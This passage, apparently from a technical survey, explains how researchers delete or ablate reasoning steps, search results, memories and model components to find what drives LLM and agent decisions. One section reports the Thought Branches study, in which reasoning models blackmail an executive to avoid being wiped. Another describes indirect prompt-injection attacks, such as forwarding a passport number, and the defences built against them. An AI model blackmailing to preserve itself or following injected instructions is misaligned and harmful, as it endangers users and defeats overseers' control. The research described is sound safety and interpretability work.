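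## Removing one step and regenerating the rest of the run

A deletion test also works on things the agent wrote or found during the run, such as a sentence of its reasoning, a search result or a stored memory. The experimenter keeps everything before a chosen step, removes or replaces that step, and lets the agent regenerate the rest of the run. If the agent samples at random, the experimenter compares many continuations with the step to many without it.

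### Stopping the reasoning early

An older method cuts the reasoning short instead of regenerating it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the answer had stopped changing well before the end, the paper treated the remaining reasoning as post hoc, meaning written after the answer was settled.

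Lanham and colleagues illustrate this by asking a model for the value of 5!, which is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. With its full reasoning, the model answers 120. If they stop it after it writes out the multiplication but before it gives the result, it answers 50. In a second test, they insert a mistake into the reasoning, giving the product as 100, and the model answers 100.

Stopping a run early can make the wrong step look decisive. Suppose a model decides near the beginning to use a method that always ends with the same calculation. If the experimenter asks for an answer at any point before that calculation, the model gets it wrong. The correct answer then seems to depend entirely on the calculation, although the early decision made that calculation almost inevitable.

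### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model finish. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence Sᵢ, the method works as follows:

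1. Keep the trace up to and including Sᵢ, generate 100 continuations, and record the final answers.
2. Keep only the sentences before Sᵢ and generate 100 continuations. Each begins with a new sentence, Tᵢ, in place of Sᵢ.
3. Discard the continuations in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

Step 3 is necessary because the model often writes the same thing again. A program checks for this by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computing how similar two lists are. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data.

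The importance of Sᵢ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

Here P(a) is the share of continuations without Sᵢ that end in answer a, Q(a) is the share with Sᵢ, and the sum is over all answers. The importance is zero if the shares are the same with and without the sentence. If there are two possible answers, and the first has a share of 50 percent without the sentence and 60 percent with it, the importance is .5 × ln(.5/.6) + .5 × ln(.5/.4), or about .02. If the first answer's share with the sentence is 90 percent instead, the importance is about .51.

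Calculations seemed to matter most when Bogdan and colleagues forced early answers, but when they regenerated the rest of the trace, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including any in which the model went back on an earlier step. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits becomes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. A decision to check the leading digit could therefore change the answer, while the addition that follows it is routine.

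As a check, the researchers also stopped later text from attending to a given sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results of the two methods correlated only weakly, averaging .20.

### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a decision with an apparent motive. It used a fictional scenario in which a model called Alex handles a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

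The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or making a plan.

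At first, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. The trouble was that a deleted idea could return a few sentences later. To measure how persistent an idea is, Macar and colleagues used a resilience score:

1. Delete the sentence and regenerate everything after it.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the deleted one.
3. If it is similar enough, delete that sentence too and regenerate from there.
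4. Repeat until nothing similar appears.

The score is the number of rounds the idea survives. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest scores in all four models, at roughly one to four rounds.

The researchers then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Self-preservation sentences scored about .001 to .003, and planning sentences scored higher. By a standard inequality, a divergence of .003 means that no outcome's probability changed by more than about four percentage points. Chance alone can easily produce such values. If we toss a fair coin 100 times and then toss it another 100 times, the divergence between the two sets of results averages about .01.

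The second measure favours planning sentences, so their contrast with self-preservation sentences is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the experimenter deletes a plan to threaten Kyle, and the plan returns in 70 of 100 continuations. The measure counts only the other 30, and few of those are likely to end in blackmail, because a model rarely blackmails someone without first writing a plan. Requiring the plan to be absent therefore comes close to requiring a different decision. This is not true of self-preservation sentences, since a model can threaten Kyle without mentioning its survival.

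### A stated reason and the reason for the decision

The models blackmailed Kyle about as often when the sentence stating a self-preservation motive was removed. Inserting extra sentences about self-preservation also made almost no difference. These results partly undermine the natural reading of the traces, that the model blackmailed him because it wanted to survive. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are rationalisations and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan.

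But a model can still act on a motive after the sentence stating it is deleted. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt, as did an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. The model could respond to both without mentioning survival. To test whether the threat of replacement mattered, an experimenter would have to remove it from the emails and run the model again from the beginning. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it does not settle whether current models act to preserve themselves.

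Some sentences also predict a decision well while barely affecting it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. When the reasoning included "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the applicant 99 percent of the time, but the sentence had very little effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Remarks that an applicant was overqualified did make a rejection more likely.

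### Replacements that the model could have written

Macar and colleagues also tried to steer the models away from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from a different trace by the same model. For a fourth group, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

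The first three groups barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. The sentences that the model generated on the spot had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion:

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
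| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Generated at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The handwritten sentences usually changed the plan, but the models often ended up blackmailing Kyle anyway. The new plan was not always better. After one handwritten question about whether this was the right approach, a model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and began to consider using his affair against him.

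A language model has no record of having written a sentence apart from the sentence itself, so if its own sentences work better than handwritten ones, they must say something different or fit the surrounding text better. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear almost anywhere and is easy to ignore.

Text from outside can still have a large effect. When Hao and colleagues planted thoughts telling a model to leave Einstein off a list, it usually did. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) also reports a strong effect, using pairs of file-management tasks that differed only in whether a certain file was initially locked. The researchers first had the agent reason about each version. In a variant where a later message changed the file's status, they gave Qwen3-8B the reasoning from the version in which the file ended up unlocked, and the agent moved the locked file in 39 pairs.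 When they kept that reasoning and changed only the task history, its decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

A handwritten edit that doesn't change the decision is therefore weak evidence that the step did not matter, because that particular sentence may not have influenced the model.

### A hint's effect after the hint is gone

When an experimenter deletes something partway through a run, the reasoning may already reflect it. Macar and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

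They then placed the first sentence of the trace after the same question, without the hint, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

The researchers call this nudged reasoning. They argue that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In support, they found that the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint.

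The rising curve is weaker evidence than it seems. All 40 traces ended in B, the hinted answer, and the model will become more likely to answer B as it sees more of any trace that ends there. Some of these traces might have reached B without the hint. If the hint raised the probability of B from 30 to 40 percent, as many as three quarters of the B answers could have occurred anyway. Traces that reached B with no hint would be a fair comparison.

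Still, the experiment shows why the timing of a deletion matters. The hint may have mattered a great deal even if the model still answers B after an experimenter removes the hint but keeps the reasoning that followed it. To measure the hint's full effect, the experimenter has to remove it before the reasoning begins and regenerate everything after that point.

### Deleting one search result

A search agent's early results can affect its answer by changing what it searches for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search finds a passage that names the governor as Linda Lingle but does not mention her party. The agent then searches for her name and finds the party in another passage. Nobody could answer the question from the first passage alone, but the agent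 needed it to know whom to look up.

To find out how common this is, the researchers ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search up to four times and read up to ten passages per search. The researchers deleted each passage it read from the results, one at a time, keeping the earlier part of the run unchanged and regenerating the rest at temperature zero. This produced 23,322 comparisons.

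They scored each passage by whether deleting it made the final answer worse, made the next search less successful, or increased the number of turns. They rescaled and added these three measures, so a passage whose deletion had no effect scored 1.4. Separately, they measured how much each passage helped a model that saw only that passage and the question.

The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −.026, where zero means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For 35.7 percent of the passages, deleting the passage hurt the agent even though the passage didn't help on its own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these bridge documents.

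The researchers warn against treating the 35.7 percent as a separate discovery. Only 3.3 percent of the passages helped the model that read them alone, and deletion hurt the agent in about 36.9 percent of cases. If the two scores were unrelated, we would expect 35.6 percent of passages to be bridge documents. They also replaced the first score with two standard measures of search relevance and got 27.2 percent, but they had to leave out more than half of the passages because the two measures disagreed.

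Chance can also inflate the count of bridge documents. After a deletion, the final answers were on average very slightly better, by about .02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual scores varied widely in both directions. We would expect something like this if deleting almost any passage could send the agent down a different path, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The researchers expect the remaining randomness to matter little across so many comparisons. That is reasonable for an average, but not for the share of scores above 1.4, because random variation pushes some harmless deletions above that threshold and nothing cancels them out. Replaying the runs with no deletion, and with the deleted passage replaced by an irrelevant one, would show how many bridge documents to expect by chance.

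The researchers also found that names typical of the relevant passages appeared in the agent's next query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for names found only in irrelevant passages. This fits the Hawaii example, but it is a correlation, and the agent could have taken some of those names from the question itself.

### Deleting a stored memory

A decision can also depend on a record that the agent stored weeks earlier. Peng and colleagues, whose system tests stored records before a coding agent acts, also compared corrupting a record with removing it:

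| The record in question | Tasks completed correctly and safely | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the corrupted record prevented most of the unsafe actions but hardly improved the success rate, because the agent still lacked the information it needed. Someone who compared only the success rates with and without the corrupted record might conclude that the record barely mattered.

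Deleting a record may also fail to remove the information in it. Many agents write summaries of past conversations, and these remain after the original record is deleted. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented secrets, deleted the original records, and then asked about the secrets. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B revealed the secret after a single question in about two thirds of cases. Matching agents that had never received the secret never produced it, so the others could not have been guessing. A deletion test on such an agent would underestimate how much its decisions depended on the information, unless the experimenter also deleted everything the agent had derived from it.

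Changing a memory record can disturb an agent for reasons unrelated to the record's content. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) therefore includes a version of the placebo control that alters a record unrelated to the question. If the agent's answer changes anyway, its use of memory is unstable.

### Deleting the user's request

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's messages, and one message might tell the agent to forward the user's passport number. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects such attacks by deleting the user's request. If the agent is working for the user, its actions should change when the request is gone, so if it takes the same action anyway, the instruction probably came from somewhere else.

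Masked re-execution runs the agent a second time on everything it has read, but replaces the user's task with a neutral request: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." Before the original agent uses a tool, the system compares the proposed call with every call from the second run and stops the agent if any is sufficiently similar. The comparison includes earlier calls because the second run has no user task to finish first and may reach the attacker's instruction sooner.

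With GPT-4o and the strongest of four attacks, this reduced the attackers' success rate from 51 percent to just under 1 percent, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 80 to 68 percent. The system raised false alarms on nine of 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. The agent's actions came from those instructions, so it took them again in the second run. Zhu and colleagues consider these cases real security risks, but the user did ask for the actions. The test detects actions that the agent would take without this user's request, and such actions are not always attacks.

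*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite, keeping the user's request and weakening the outside content. For example, it rewrites "You should send the report" as "The text states that the report should be sent". If the agent no longer proposes the action, the system blocks it. Simple attacks never succeeded in the paper's tests, but attacks designed to defeat the system succeeded 6.6 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5.

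At each step of the second run, He and colleagues give the agent the exact actions it had taken by that point in the original run, along with the weakened content, and ask only for the next action. If the agent reran the task freely, it might make the same calls in a different order, and small differences could build up until the two runs no longer matched. Fixing the earlier actions isolates the content's effect on the next decision, but leaves out any effect the content had through those earlier actions. The method therefore suits a system that checks every step, but would be a poor way to measure the content's effect on a whole run.

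### Averages and the original run

One objection to regenerating is that the continuations are all new runs, so they cannot establish what would have happened in the original one. This limit applies to any sampled output, but large effects leave less doubt. Suppose an agent chooses blackmail in 90 of 100 continuations with a sentence and 10 of 100 without it. If these shares are accurate, Tian and Pearl's bounds imply that at least 89 percent of the blackmail decisions after that sentence depended on it.

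The continuations are also closer to the original run than a new run would be, because they share its text up to the deleted step. But this makes the result specific to that text. A sentence may affect the decision in one trace but not in another where the earlier steps have already determined it.

### Deciding what counts as removed

Another objection concerns the similarity threshold. Both studies of reasoning traces set it at the median, so about half of all sentence pairs automatically count as different. In *Thought Anchors* the median is .8, so a replacement that scores .79 counts as a removal even though it may express much the same idea. A program can also score two sentences as similar because they share most of their words, even if one says to threaten Kyle and the other says not to.

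Errors of the first kind make a sentence seem less important, because some of the continuations "without" it still contain its idea. They also lower its resilience score, because the program stops deleting too soon. These errors could partly explain the low scores for self-preservation if models express self-preservation in more varied words than they use for plans. An experimenter can check by repeating the analysis with several thresholds and reading a sample of the replacements.

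The threshold matters less when the items are easier to compare, and two calls to send money to the same account are easier to match than two sentences about survival. Zhu and colleagues tried five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 for matching tool calls, and the attackers' success rate stayed between 0.95 and 1.11 percent.

### Tools that cannot go back

An experimenter can restore the text of a run exactly, but cannot always restore the world the agent acted on. Replaying a search is safe if the collection of articles stays the same, as it did for Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. If the agent has sent an email or deleted a database, the experimenter cannot return to the state before that action.

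Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CausalFlow* when they tried to find the steps responsible for failed runs. They replaced one step at a time with a corrected version and checked whether the run would then succeed. They could execute the new code for programming tasks, but relied on a predicted outcome for mathematics, web search and medical browsing. They report successful repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. Of these repairs, 201 were for programming tasks, and the other 354, almost two thirds, were successful only according to the system's prediction.

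Another way around the problem is to avoid regenerating anything. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the action the agent took and calculate how its probability changes without a given sentence, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with answers. They also calculate the action's probability given that sentence alone. This avoids having to rerun tools or use a program to judge whether two actions are alike.

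In one of the eight test cases, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this mainly to an earlier message in which the user reported ignoring the assistant's advice, buying an expensive laptop and coming out ahead. However, a lower probability for the recorded action does not show what the assistant would have recommended instead.

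## Removing parts of the model itself

The tests so far delete text from the prompt or from the run. With an openly available model, an experimenter can also leave the text alone and ablate part of the network, which means neutralising it while the model runs. Deleting Forward Chaining from the prompt can test whether the answer depended on that file, but an experimenter needs ablation to find out whether the prompt affected the answer through a particular component.

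A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a block of simple units called neurons. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the final total.

A model's prediction can depend on information in the prompt even when removing the parts that normally use that information barely changes the prediction. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, it predicts "John", so the prediction depends on the names in the prompt. Three attention heads, called name movers, help put the right name into the output. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three barely affects the result.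 The right name's score is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's, and it is still 2.29 higher without the three heads, because eight other heads make up most of the loss.

Conversely, ablating a component can spoil an answer even if the component carries nothing about the prompt's subject. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" also tells the model, among other things, that the text is in English and that it states a fact about a location. The answer could depend on components that handle any of these.

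### What to put in place of an activation

The later layers need some number where the component's output was, so every ablation is really a replacement. Researchers mainly use four kinds:

| Replacement | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means that the component has nothing to report |
| The component's average output | The average is neutral for every input |
| Its output on another input | The other input differs only in the respect under test |
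| An optimised constant | The constant that does least damage adds no information of its own |

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows how it can fail to be. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The midpoint, 4, favours neither. Setting the output to zero moves it below 2, so later layers receive a stronger "false" signal than the false statement itself would produce.

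Replacing a value with the average can also fail. Suppose a second pair of statements gives 9 and 7, which makes the average over all four statements 6. Mean ablation then leaves the first true statement at 6, but moves the second from 9 to 6, below its false counterpart at 7.

A value from another input, known as resample ablation, is at least one that the model really produces. But it brings information about the other input with it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore distinguished two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of what the component said about the current input. *Spoofing* is the harm from false or contradictory information in the replacement. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they proposed using the constant

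a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the least damaging constant. If the replacement is random, its average damage is the average of the damage done by the constants it is drawn from, which cannot be lower than the damage done by the least damaging one.

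Li and Janson tested the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as substituting the average. By their reasoning, most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing.

The optimised constant also has a weakness, because the experimenter fits it to a particular set of inputs. If the right answer to every puzzle in the set were "True", the constant could supply "True", and a component that normally computed the answer would look unimportant. A set with varied answers makes it harder for a constant to replace the component in this way.

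Some later work has adopted optimal ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour), includes it, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) lists it beside resampling and averages. But researchers have not settled on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* mainly uses zeros as replacement values, with averages as a check, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) takes its replacement values from an altered prompt.

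The choice of replacement values can decide the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits worked slightly better on the group of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when removed parts were given resampled values, but in none when they were given averages, and it vanished with zeros. By contrast, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the relevant heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values from a matched prompt. Agreement between methods is much better evidence than a result from one method.

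### Patching in both directions

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another. It needs two prompts that differ in the respect under test. For the puzzle about Alex, the "clean" prompt could contain Forward Chaining and the "corrupted" one Problem Formalization, edited to the same length. The experimenter can then copy in either direction:

- *Denoising* puts clean values into the corrupted run. If the clean answer returns, the component was sufficient to restore it.
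- *Noising* puts corrupted values into the clean run. If the clean answer disappears, the component was necessary to maintain it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show why these are different tests. In each circuit, components A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. The first circuit's output is on only if both A and B are on, while the second's is on if at least one of them is.

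| Circuit | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Output stays off, because B is still off | Output goes off |
| A or B | Output comes on | Output stays on, because B is still on |

Denoising therefore misses components that work only together, and noising misses components that have a backup. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that people often call a set of components "the" mechanism after showing only that changing those components changes the output. Other components might serve equally well, and the paper recommends testing both directions.

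Denoising a component can restore the answer even if other components did most of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Noising the head shows that it was also necessary.

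Patching and ablation can also give different results for the same component. If the component's output is the same in both runs, patching it changes nothing, but setting it to zero might do great damage. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, without further assumptions, neither effect sets a limit on the other.

Patching only part of a component's output can also change the answer through a route that neither original run used, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Suppose the output consists of two numbers, a and b. In the clean run a is 1, and in the corrupted run it is −1, but it has no effect on later layers. b is 0 in both runs, but would change the answer if it rose. An experimenter who patches only the average of a and b raises it from −½ to ½ and keeps the difference between them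 fixed. This adds 1 to each number, so b becomes 1, a value it had in neither run, and the answer changes. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers contest this account.

### When later layers make up the loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that compensation is common. They gave Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the predicted token's score. They then replaced that output with values from other prompts and measured how far the score actually fell.

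McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to lower the leading token's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, because ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers, the score fell by less. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lowered the score lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The researchers named the attention layer's response after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads, though they admit the comparison is loose.

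In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the right token's score sometimes rose after the ablation.

Some of this repair is only arithmetic. Before computing its scores, a model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then

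change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Deleting the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Because the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, though no other component did anything differently. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

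### Backups or counterweights?

Self-repair may come from a later component that was already cancelling part of the ablated component's effect, rather than from a backup that switches on when something breaks. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score, and a later one always subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds. Ablating the first removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though the later component has not taken over the first one's role.

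Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the usual explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength of those neurons' signal in steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing new until the signal drops far enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Of 81 later directions (neurons or similar small units), 68 responded roughly linearly, with 52 opposing the main neurons and 16 reinforcing them.

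Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. But the experiment covers one task and one output token, and the researchers chose directions whose outputs favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "wrong".

This kind of opposition also appears in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added.

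But counterweights may explain only part of the repair. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the eight backup heads' direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs reduced the right name's lead by a further 0.57, so their response accounted for part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both patterns in one model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress copied words suppressed less.

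On either account, a small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a component did little in the original run, because the network may contain redundant components. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of it in the intact model, including the effect of ablating it alone. To find backups, they ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads working and once without them, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect when the main heads are absent. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model.

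### Models that reason without words

Some models do part of their reasoning in hidden states, lists of numbers that they feed back into themselves instead of writing text. That part of the reasoning has no sentences to read or delete. Researchers have tried to decode these "latent thoughts", and some of the results look like reasoning.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz et al., 2026) tested two such patterns in versions of GPT-2 small. The first comes from Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent thoughts during training. On puzzles that require following links through a network, Coconut's thoughts seem to explore several paths at once and then settle on those that lead to the target. The second comes from CODI, which trains a model to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts. On arithmetic problems, these thoughts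 often decode into intermediate results.

Both patterns also appeared in a control model that learned fixed "pause" tokens in place of the hidden states. It matched Coconut's apparent search, and its tokens decoded into correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. The search pattern was reversed in a second control, a Coconut model trained with its stages partly mixed up. The patterns therefore cannot show that feeding hidden states back produces a search or a scratchpad.

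The researchers then removed the thoughts, or the pause tokens, and measured accuracy:

| Model | Link puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut solved the link puzzles just as well without any thoughts, even though its search pattern had looked meaningful. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's accuracy by 28 percentage points and CODI's by 16.

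The mixed-stages model did *better* at arithmetic without its thoughts, possibly because it had practised at different stages of the change from written to latent reasoning and could go back to working in words. Its score of 39.1 percent is close to the 41.9 percent of a GPT-2 trained to write out all its reasoning. If this explanation is right, part of Coconut's drop in score could come from a lack of practice without thoughts.

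In a patching test, Aswal and colleagues ran each problem with a corrupted prompt and restored the clean thoughts. On the link puzzles, this recovered nothing. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together recovered more of the original output than restoring the prompt positions did, for both Coconut models and CODI. In the mixed-stages model, the thoughts could steer the output towards the original answer, although the model could solve the problems without them.

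The researchers conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. As further evidence, they amplified, by up to 100 times, the directions in the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive. On the link puzzles, this changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. But such strong amplification shows how the thoughts could affect answers, which may be very different from how they affected them in an ordinary run. The models were also small, used only six thoughts, and were trained separately for each task.

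### Side effects

Ablation can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce, so the objection about strange inputs is stronger here. Even interventions aimed at a single fact have side effects. Ravfogel and colleagues measured these by generating text with the same random noise before and after changing a model. If a change had no side effects, unrelated sentences would stay exactly the same.

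Researchers used an editing method called MEMIT to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also steered models towards honesty or a different gender by shifting internal values, and compared a Llama model with a version trained to follow instructions. For each change, they took 500 continuations of the opening words of random Wikipedia sentences and regenerated them with the changed model. MEMIT was the most precise method, but its sentences still differed from the originals by about 10 to 15 percent, measured by how much editing it would take to turn one into the other.

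This measure can exaggerate a small disturbance, since one changed word may alter all the words after it. It still shows that the edits affected text unrelated to the Louvre or koalas.

The Louvre edit was also incomplete. Of 75 sentences that had originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6 percent now placed it in Rome and 45.4 percent still placed it in Paris. Other details changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a Pope Hadrian.

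Ablation, editing and steering all change internal values that may serve several purposes, so a changed answer after an ablation could come from general damage. One check is to remove the same number of parts at random. *Circuit Condensation* did this for the task with Mary and John, cutting connections between components rather than removing whole components. Cutting the circuit's connections reduced median accuracy to 52 percent, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 98 percent.

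An experimenter who suspects that certain heads carry the procedure from Forward Chaining can also check this by ablating the same heads on puzzles with no file. If just as many answers change, the heads probably do something more general than carry the file's procedure.
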